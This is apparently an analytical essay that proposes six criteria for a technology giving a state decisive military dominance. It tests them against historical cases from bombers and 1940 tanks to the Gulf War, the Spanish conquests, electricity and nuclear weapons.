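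*Offensive effect* means that the technology helps attackers more than defenders. The criterion comes from the offense-defense debate, and Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of attack cost to defense cost is a way to measure it. A manufacturing process that made every weapon ten times cheaper would not meet this criterion, because it would lower the cost of mines and interceptors as much as that of tanks and missiles and leave the ratio unchanged. The process could still meet all the other criteria if a state kept it secret for long enough, and that state could overwhelm any rival because it would in effect be ten times richer.

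A technology must therefore have an offensive effect to favor attackers, but it does not strictly need one for its first owner to dominate.

A technology is decisive if using it ends the opponent's ability to resist or retaliate. According to Pimpale, mutual assured destruction works only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage matters to the attacker. A decisive technology must remove at least one of these conditions. It could kill the leaders before they give the order, destroy the missiles, or protect the attacker's population in shelters.

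For Patell and Guest, a decisive technology can leave some retaliation possible, as long as the expected harm from it falls below an unacceptable level. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a sequel to Pimpale's essay, says that a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disarm all other states simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage.

A weapon that works in every domain and reliably destroys 95 percent of its targets would probably end a war against an opponent without nuclear weapons, but it could still fall short against a nuclear-armed one. If the opponent has 200 nuclear warheads, ten would survive, which is enough to destroy ten cities. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani therefore argue, in an interview with Rodriguez, that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes.

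*Usability* means that the holder can use the technology, or credibly threaten to, without destroying what the holder wants to gain or keep. This criterion draws on Pimpale's argument about willingness and on Delaney's distinction between winning and winning with little loss. A poison that killed every enemy soldier, reached every base and ship, and had no antidote would meet the other criteria. But if it also spread back to the attacker's country and ruined its harvests for ten years, no ordinary government would use it. A technology can be usable even if victory brings heavy losses, as long as the war leaves the holder better off than peace would have. Delaney notes that even a state with a decisive advantage over China might prefer to leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from the state's own growth and sacrifice its gains from trade.

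*Durability* means that the advantage lasts longer than rivals need to counter or copy the technology. Under Coates's definition, it must last indefinitely. This seems too strict for a weapon, whose advantage has to last only until the holder has won and secured its victory. After that, as Bostrom suggested, the holder can use its position to stop others from catching up. How long the advantage must last therefore depends on the war. Suppose a jammer blocks every enemy radio, satellite link and network, and the enemy needs three weeks to build equipment that resists it. Three weeks might be enough to seize a capital, but not to occupy a country whose army can then communicate with its commanders again.

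The defenders' speed matters as much as the attacker's lead. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that systems critical to strategic defense generally take a very long time to modify, so AI could find weaknesses in them faster than anyone could repair them. The same paper also notes that the United States has developed, but chosen not to deploy, a range of alternatives that do not share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. An attacker's advantage may therefore be shorter, because a country with existing designs can respond faster than one starting from nothing.

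*Reliability* means that the holder can know before using the technology that it will work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) provides a simple way to see why this matters. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

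πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

so the smallest prize that would justify an attack is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the attempt costs 1 and retaliation costs 100, the formula gives:

| Probability that the strike succeeds | Smallest prize that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 95% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

A government has to use its own estimate of π when deciding whether to attack. Suppose a weapon would work perfectly and meets the other five criteria, but nobody can test it at full scale. If its owner thinks it has an even chance of working, an attack is worthwhile only if the gains from success exceed the damage from retaliation, and a cautious government will not use the weapon.

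Even excellent scientists can get estimates of this kind badly wrong. Bostrom recounts that before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. They could discover their error in a test, but an attacker cannot test a disarming strike on a real opponent before launching it.

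The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, but a real one might destroy most of the enemy's weapons and leave the rest. It also assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace, which it values at zero, but a government that expects an attack next week has less to lose by going first.

### Weapons that have to stay secret

Pimpale also distinguishes *public* capabilities, which still work after others learn about them, from *covert* ones, which don't. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a public capability. Their owner can make rivals back down by threatening to use them, and may never have to use them. A drone swarm that an AI laboratory has built without its government's knowledge would be covert. Pimpale thinks that public capabilities will usually belong to states, while private groups could also hold covert ones. Covert capabilities also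 tend to cause more harm, because their owner has to use them to benefit from them.

Secrecy makes several of the criteria harder to meet together. A full-scale test improves reliability but may reveal the weapon, and its advantage would then no longer be durable. An owner who keeps the weapon secret cannot use it to coerce anyone and can use it only in an attack. The first attack has to be decisive, because afterward the victim will know what to defend against.

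Disclosure is also difficult because rivals have to believe it. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes how the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear device from radioactive samples that British and American weather aircraft collected on special paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials doubted that their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence. The article predicts that advances in AI will be harder to detect, since software leaves nothing in the air for aircraft to collect.

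Rivals can also overestimate an attacker's capabilities. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), even a false impression that an enemy could locate a country's nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are exposed may use them early.

### Whether anything could meet the criteria

The six criteria are demanding, but meeting one can make a technology more likely to meet another. A weapon that leaves the enemy with nothing to fight with also leaves it with few means of developing a counter, so a technology that is decisive enough will tend to be durable as well. The chance of meeting all six is therefore higher than it would be if the criteria were independent. In that case, a technology with a 70 percent chance of meeting each one would have only a 12 percent chance of meeting them all.

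We can also fairly easily describe a world in which a weapon would come close to meeting the criteria. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroyed other nuclear weapons over a much wider radius, and nobody could reliably detect a launch. Whichever side struck first might then have survived relatively unscathed, though it might have been wrong to expect this, since war planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter. None of these changes seems absurd. If only one side had possessed such an arsenal, the arsenal would have met most of the criteria, but whether it met the usability criterion would have depended largely on its effect on the climate.

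European overseas conquest is also a near case. Bostrom observes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and the projection of force overseas destroyed civilizations in the Americas, Australia and elsewhere. The Europeans' advantage lasted for centuries, and their victims had no way to retaliate against Europe. But the advantage was not purely technological, since epidemics and local allies contributed much to the conquests of Mexico and Peru.

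How hard the criteria are to meet depends largely on the opponent. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A modern armored division would have met most of the criteria against any kingdom of that time, as long as its fuel lasted, but it would meet far fewer against a state with nuclear submarines.

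People who make weaker claims can also relax the criteria. For example, someone who predicts only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance does not have to show that the technology would prevent nuclear retaliation. But the skeptic is right that governments shouldn't ignore a weapon that meets only four of the six criteria, because it could still win a regional war or frighten a rival into starting one.

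### Several technologies together

The other objection is that states fight wars with many technologies at once. Bostrom's definition refers to "advantages", plural, and his later paper uses "technology" broadly enough to include organizational techniques and ideas. Amadori and colleagues list technologies that might together give a state dominance, including cyberattacks, drone swarms, missile defenses and "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy. Pimpale looks for pathways that would each be sufficient alone, but expects a real attack to combine some of them.

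This objection is correct, so the criteria should apply to the whole set of technologies. Two technologies that each fall short may be enough together. In the earlier example, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of 200 warheads left ten. If the attacker also had a shield that stopped nine out of ten incoming warheads, it could expect one to get through. Neither would be decisive alone, but some governments might accept the combined result.

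However, combining technologies makes an attack less reliable if all of them have to work. Suppose an attack needs a cyber operation to blind the enemy, drones to destroy its launchers, and a shield to stop whatever is left. If each works with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, all three work only 73 percent of the time. With the same costs as in the table, the smallest prize that justifies the attack rises from 12 to about 39. If any one of the technologies would be enough, combining them makes the attack more reliable. Two independent methods that could each disarm the enemy 90 percent of the time would both fail only 1 percent of the time.

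If every part is necessary, the plan is also less durable, because it fails once rivals counter any one part, and all the parts have to be ready at the same time.

Arguing from sets also lets a plan's defender add another invention whenever a critic finds a gap, so no one can ever show that the plan would fail. To prevent this, the defender has to say which technologies are in the set and which of them must work for the plan to succeed.

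## How earlier conventional technologies fare against the criteria

Before the atomic bomb, people expected the bomber, more often than any other weapon, to win wars by itself. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in the 1920s that nobody could stop a large fleet of bombers, and that a country whose cities were burning would surrender while its army and navy were still intact. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". If Douhet was right, the bomber had breadth, because success in the air would settle the war on land and at sea.

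This claim was reasonable in 1932. Bombers flew nearly as fast as fighters, and defenders could detect them only by sight or sound, which often left the fighters too little time to climb.

### Bombers and radar

Britain found the answer, radar, while investigating another imagined wonder weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Air Ministry, worried by rumors of a German "death ray", asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into it. He thought a death ray was unlikely but said that using radio waves to detect aircraft was more promising. By the summer of 1940, radar stations covered Britain's southern and eastern coasts. They reported to control rooms by telephone, and controllers directed fighters by radio. The German air force lost so many aircraft that by autumn it had mostly stopped bombing Britain by day.

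Bombers got through at night but rarely hit their targets. A 1941 British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Bombing also harmed the population much less than governments had feared. In 1937, British planners expected a two-month German campaign to kill about 600,000 people, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

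The Allies bombed Germany far more heavily, yet German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. In October 1943 the Americans lost 60 of 291 bombers in one daylight raid on Schweinfurt, and they largely gave up raids deep into Germany until long-range fighters could escort them. The balance then moved back toward the attacker. By one estimate that Ding and Dafoe cite, Allied jamming and other electronic countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective. Bombing did serious damage in the last year of the war, especially to fuel production, but Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it. Japan surrendered before an invasion, but only after a blockade, the atomic bombings and a Soviet declaration of war.

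Bombing might have been decisive if the Allies had chosen different targets, but a weapon that is decisive only when its owner picks the right target out of dozens is not reliable. The US government's postwar survey, which Ding and Dafoe quote, concluded that systematic attacks on Germany's electricity supply would have severely crippled its war industry. Electricity had started near the top of the Allied target list and then slipped down it. If the survey is right, the Allies learned which target to pick only after the war.

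The bomber therefore lost most of its predicted advantage before anyone had used it on that scale. Even so, fear of bombing contributed to Britain's decision to give way over Czechoslovakia in 1938, although the German air force could not then have carried out the attack British planners expected.

### Tanks in 1940

Tanks by themselves don't explain Germany's defeat of France in six weeks, though the campaign looks like a much better example of a decisive weapon. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks. France alone had more, many with thicker armor and better guns, so if tanks had decided the campaign, France should have done at least as well.

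The Germans had a better way of using tanks. They concentrated them in independent divisions and put radios in most of them, while most French tanks had none. A German commander could therefore redirect a column in minutes or have someone call for air support. Other armies also knew about radio and had been trying to use it for decades. According to Ding and Dafoe, aircraft first carried radios into combat in the First World War, when they worked very badly, and the German air force did not have a complete set until 1938.

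The Germans also succeeded partly because of where they attacked. French commanders expected the main attack in Belgium and sent their best mobile forces there. They thought a large army would need more than a week to get through the Ardennes forest and prepare to cross the river Meuse behind it, so they left that stretch of the river to weaker divisions. The Germans sent more than 40,000 vehicles through the forest on a few narrow roads. The traffic jams were an excellent target for bombers, but the Allies hardly attacked them. German troops crossed the Meuse on the fourth day of the campaign and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

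A German tank attack in Belgium that same week gives some idea of how much the location mattered. At Gembloux on 14 and 15 May, prepared French infantry and artillery stopped two German armored divisions that had the same kinds of tanks and radios as the divisions that had just broken through at Sedan.

The French also adapted quickly. In early June, on the river Somme, they turned villages into strongpoints that could fire in every direction and keep fighting after tanks had driven past. The Germans lost heavily in the first few days. But France had already lost its best divisions and now had about half as many as Germany, so the line broke within a week. At Kursk in 1943, the Soviet army had months to lay successive belts of minefields and anti-tank guns, and it had large reserves behind them. German armor advanced at most about 35 kilometers and never broke through. By then the Soviets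 were massing tanks themselves, and they used them to drive the Germans back over the next two years.

Armored attack was decisive against France, and Germany could use it without ruining what it wanted to gain. It had little breadth, since the tanks stopped at the Channel and Britain fought on. It was also unreliable. Many German generals thought the Ardennes plan was reckless, with good reason, because the plan depended on French mistakes that Germany could not count on.

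### The Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, the attacker, an American-led coalition, had both better weapons and better ways of using them. Its stealth aircraft were hard to see on radar, and its guided bombs could hit a single building or tank. The coalition crippled Iraq's air defenses within days and bombed Iraqi forces for over a month with little opposition before its ground troops attacked.

Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France. The best published forecast of coalition losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

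Air power, the usual explanation for Iraq's defeat, had not destroyed the Iraqi army's ability to fight. Biddle points out that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and that at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better tanks do not explain the result either. The US Marines mostly had 1960s models without the Army's heat-sensing sights or advanced armor, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost mock battles to a very skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed tanks Iraq used.

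Biddle argues that the technology let the coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where the tanks were from thousands of meters away and barely slowed a tank round. The Guard's forward observation posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews were used to leaving their vehicles when they heard explosions, so some ran for the air-raid shelters just as the ground attack began.

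At the Battle of 73 Easting, three troops of American cavalry with 68 armored vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost only one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center, recreated the battle in a computer simulation, which made it possible to rerun it with one factor changed at a time.

| Coalition technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost in simulation |
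|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No heat-sensing sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
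| Full technology, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

With all their technology, the Americans lost almost nothing when the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes, but over 70 percent of their vehicles when the Iraqis made neither. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but have much less effect when both sides are skilled.

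As Biddle explained in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), the simulation assumes American-quality troops except where someone programs in an error. The defenders in the row with neither mistake were therefore in effect American soldiers with Iraqi equipment, so the result does not mean that Iraq could have saved itself by digging deeper holes. The simulation also covers only one battle, fought in a desert during a sandstorm.

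Several analysts disagreed with Biddle. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air technology, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that the coalition won because it knew much better what was happening on the battlefield. *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (Press 2001) called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and stressed that American and British ground troops were much better trained and equipped than the Iraqis. In an earlier reply to Biddle, Press had argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. His example for skill was Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. His example for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where the Iraqis fought at close range and still lost badly.

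Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored a total of four to eleven hits at point-blank range, yet still destroyed four American tanks. The battle is therefore little evidence of how American tanks would have done against good gunners.

I think Biddle is right about the battles, but he wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few people. Press wanted to explain why it won so easily, which matters more for decisiveness. The coalition would still have retaken Kuwait if it had lost 3,000 soldiers. The low losses bear mainly on usability, because they made American leaders think they could fight wars with few casualties. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the later air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the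 belief that the United States could get its way largely through air power, even though local ground forces were fighting in both places.

The victory was decisive for Kuwait but not for Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war lasted six weeks, which gave Iraq no time to adapt, but other countries began to learn from it. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists the lessons that China's military drew, including control of the electromagnetic spectrum, attacks from the air, and the value of fortifications and minefields. It adds that students of the war often overlook how well trained the coalition's troops were. In 1999 a Serbian battery shot down an American stealth aircraft with a missile system designed decades earlier, and both sides in Ukraine now use cheap drones for precise strikes.

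### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors. The gap in weapons was wider in that case than in 1991, because the Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and oceangoing ships, all of which the Aztecs lacked. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.

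In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, AI forecaster Kokotajlo draws a different lesson from the same events. He argues against the idea that taking over the world requires being stronger than everyone else combined. In his view, Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean all conquered far larger powers with a useful but limited lead in technology, experience of conquest and skillful diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico.

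Many historians would give the Spaniards less credit overall. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had held out against the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to. Restall reports in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

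The Spaniards' retreat in 1520 shows how much their allies mattered. On the night of 30 June they tried to slip out of Tenochtitlan, and the Aztecs killed half of them along with thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. The survivors still had better weapons than their enemies, but they would probably have died if the Tlaxcaltecs had turned on them. Instead, the Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala and came back the next year with a much larger native army.

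Smallpox struck the capital in the meantime and killed Cuitláhuac, the new Aztec ruler. The epidemic weakened the defenders, but it also killed Tlaxcaltecs, so it does not obviously explain why one native army beat another. It did weaken every native state relative to the Spaniards, which mattered more once the allies expected to share in the victory. Disease cannot explain Albuquerque's success, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he captured ports such as Goa and Malacca rather than bringing down an empire on land.

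Technology still deserves some of the credit. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend argues that historians should treat it as central, provided they count ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. She rejects the legend that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, arguing that they recognized the technological gap at once and responded intelligently. Her broad definition helps explain why Spain could keep sending people to Mexico while the Aztecs could never threaten Spain. It explains less about why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521 and not ten years later. In a report by the Native American news outlet ICT, even Restall includes "the cutting-edge technology of Spanish steel" among the causes, with disease and political rivalries.

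Kokotajlo's emphasis on Spanish cunning is harder to defend. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight books on the conquests, says that local leaders often arranged the alliances for their own purposes. The Tlaxcaltecs may have thought they were using Cortés. Carballo explains that the empires they knew collected taxes and left local government alone, so they did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

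In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the Inca throne and captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532. The Incas then began to adapt. Dyck notes that they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, but by then the Spaniards held the rest of the country, including most of the people and resources the Incas would have needed to win it back.

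The conquests support Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can bring down a large state, at least if that state has powerful enemies nearby. They give less support to the comparison with sole possession of superintelligence, because the Spaniards' technology was far from overwhelming without those enemies.

### Electricity

Electricity meets the criterion of breadth better than any of these weapons, because every armed service came to depend on it. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses, and becomes more valuable as people invent things to go with it. Ding and Dafoe studied such technologies and found that electricity's effects on war were broad, slow and partly indirect.

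Electricity's main contributions to war were in communications, lighting, the control of guns and, later, radar. Many people at the time expected something more dramatic. Richard Gatling, the inventor of a famous early machine gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and thought it would bring peace. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything over hundreds of miles. Even the experts missed some of its actual uses. Bradley Fiske, the US naval officer who did most to promote electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

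The delays between discovery and military use were long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had its first radios in 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers did not want orders from shore to undermine their authority at sea. Radar, which relies on principles that Hertz discovered, became important only in the Second World War. Submarines spread faster because they were a single kind of weapon. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913.

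Electricity also made factories more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute this growth largely to cheap electricity. Electricity made the industrial powers much stronger, but it helped them defend as much as attack.

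Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies widen gaps in military power. Other scholars expect these technologies to narrow the gaps, because private companies develop them and anyone can buy them. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904, but it lacked the engineers and factories to build on this. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Their evidence comes mainly from one technology, electricity, and shows a lasting advantage over a laggard, not over a peer. Germany's electrical industry was among the best in the world, but Germany lost to countries whose electrical industries were also among the best.

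Radio also helped both attackers and defenders in 1940. In May it helped German tanks break through in France, and that summer radio and radar helped British fighters stop the German air force.

### How much time the defender had

The table scores each case against the six criteria. The judgments are rough, and most would change with a different opponent.

| | Breadth | Offensive effect | Decisiveness | Usability | Durability | Reliability |
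|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber, 1932–45 | No | Varied with radar, escorts and jamming | No | Yes, at heavy cost | No | No |
| Armored attack, 1940 | No | Yes, against thin defenses | Against France only | Yes | Two or three years | No |
| Stealth and precision, 1991 | Partly | Mostly against unskilled defenders | For Kuwait only | Yes | Longer than the war | For victory, not for losses |
| Spanish technology, 1519–72 | Yes, on land and at sea | Yes, with allies | Only with allies | Yes | Yes | No |
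| Electricity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only over less industrial states | No |

None of the five technologies meets all six criteria. Usability was the easiest to meet, as we should expect of weapons that governments chose to use. Reliability was the hardest. Even in 1991, when the coalition could be confident of winning, its planners badly misjudged the losses it would suffer.

The durability of an advantage depended less on how good the technology was than on how long the defender could survive while adapting. France worked out how to fight tanks in about a month, but had lost the campaign by then. Britain and the Soviet Union faced much the same German army but had more time to adapt, Britain because of the Channel and the Soviet Union because it had enough territory and people to lose several armies and raise new ones.

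Copying a technology usually takes longer than countering it, because copying may require new industries. Townsend does not believe one scholar's suggestion that the Aztecs, with better luck, might have modernized as Japan did in the nineteenth century. The Aztecs had two years, while Japan had about 50 between the arrival of American warships in 1853 and its defeat of Russia in 1905. No foreign power tried to conquer Japan in that time.

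## How nuclear weapons fare against the criteria

The victim of a large nuclear attack would have less than an hour to adapt, whereas France had a month in 1940. No other weapon destroys so much so quickly, which makes nuclear weapons the best candidate in history for a technology that is decisive in every domain.

How well nuclear weapons meet the six criteria depends on who else has them. A state may have the only nuclear weapons, as the United States did until 1949. It may instead face a nuclear-armed rival whose weapons it could destroy before the rival fired them, or one that could retaliate after any attack.

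### What they can do in each domain

The American armed services acquired nuclear weapons for almost every kind of mission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the Air Force has used 42 types, the Navy and Marine Corps 34, and the Army 21.

On land, nuclear weapons work best against fixed, concentrated targets such as cities, ports and supply depots. Armies can spread out to limit the damage. If a bomb disables every tank within 500 meters, it covers about 0.8 square kilometers. Against a division with 300 tanks spread evenly over 100 square kilometers, each such bomb would disable two or three. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging one armored division in the desert would have taken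 a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

Using so many weapons can ruin the country the army is fighting over. NATO was defending West Germany, but in its 1955 exercise Carte Blanche, air forces simulated more than 300 nuclear strikes, mostly on German soil. The organizers estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died.

In July 1946, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs on more than 90 ships anchored at Bikini Atoll. The first exploded in the air and sank five. The second exploded underwater, sank several more, and drenched most of the rest in radioactive water that sailors could not scrub off. But these ships were stationary and close together, whereas a fleet at sea keeps moving and its ships can sail miles apart.

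Air bases are easy targets because runways cannot move and the aircraft are usually parked close to them. Aircraft in flight are much harder to hit. In the 1950s the United States armed some of its fighters with a nuclear rocket, the Genie, so that they could destroy Soviet bombers without a direct hit. This was a defensive use, so nuclear weapons don't automatically favor the attacker.

The best evidence about space comes from the Starfish Prime test of 9 July 1962, in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt of radiation that damaged satellites passing through it. At least six failed in the following months, including Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and the American communications satellite Telstar, which had gone into orbit the day after the test. An attacker that did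 this in a war would lose its own satellites along with the enemy's.

The same explosion sent out an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the bomb knocked electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons gave off a burst of radio energy as they curved in Earth's magnetic field. This burst drove currents through long wires on the ground. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, the pulse put out some 300 streetlights and set off burglar alarms, but most of the lights stayed on. Modern electronics are more delicate, but armed forces shield much of their most important equipment, and nobody has tested such a pulse on a modern country. A pulse also only breaks computers, whereas a cyberattack might read an enemy's messages or take control of its drones.

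Nuclear weapons can therefore do harm in all five domains, but they cannot take or hold anything. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, points out that a state making demands often wants to seize territory, rescue hostages or free a conquered people, and that nuclear weapons are useless for all of these. A bomb could kill the troops guarding a disputed city, but it might destroy the city too. So nuclear weapons have breadth only if the damage, or the fear of it, makes the enemy stop fighting everywhere.

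### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* For much of that time it had very few bombs. In early 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven, and had not assembled any of them. It had about 50 by mid-1948 and 170 a year later. The early bombs weighed nearly five metric tons each, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, and a B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back.

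These limits shaped American plans. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, Pincher, from 1946. Bombers would attack from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the Navy kept the sea lanes open and the country mobilized for a possible invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary, but they didn't assume it would. They saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful way of doing what bombers had done to Germany.

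In 1949, a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The committee did not expect the attacks to destroy the population's will to fight, and thought they might even strengthen it. It also did not expect the bombing to stop Soviet troops from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

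Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. Gentile quotes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who urged a preventive nuclear war in a classified memo. In 1947, the board that evaluated the Bikini tests recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded this recommendation to President Truman and marked the relevant paragraphs. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war rather than attack immediately. Perkins (1994) explains that Russell hoped the threat would make the Soviet Union accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

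Truman rejected preventive war, and wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews and General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, publicly called for one, but only in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Anderson lost his post for it.

The American nuclear monopoly got the United States very little from the Soviet Union. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, with the United States giving up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union countered that month with the Gromyko Plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021), which would have banned the bombs first. Neither government accepted the other's plan. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia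 in 1948, and blockaded West Berlin in June of that year. The United States sent B-29s to Britain during the blockade, but these could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift supplied the city with food and coal until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.

Truman later suggested that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb. Perkovich (2017) notes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that Truman never made such a threat. The US nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but American studies at the time concluded that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years anyway.

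Stalin also hid whatever fear he felt. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, while giving his own bomb project priority over almost everything else. Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had expected the American monopoly to last up to 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953.

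### Wars against opponents without the bomb

A nuclear power still has a monopoly whenever it fights a country without nuclear weapons, and today's large arsenals are far more destructive than the American one of 1949. Yet nuclear powers have often failed to win such wars. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan after nine years, and the United States after 20. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 to force it out of Cambodia and withdrew within a month, but Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and was still fighting over Zaporizhzhia in February 2026.

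Countries without nuclear weapons have even attacked countries that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

Korea and Vietnam are imperfect examples, because the United States also had to worry about the Soviet Union, a nuclear power on the other side. But in the Falklands War, Argentina had no nuclear-armed protector, and Britain still used only conventional forces.

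Scholars disagree about why nuclear powers held back from using their weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed after 1945 that led leaders to see using nuclear weapons as wrong and almost unthinkable. T. V. Paul puts more weight on prudence, arguing that leaders worried about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent for others.

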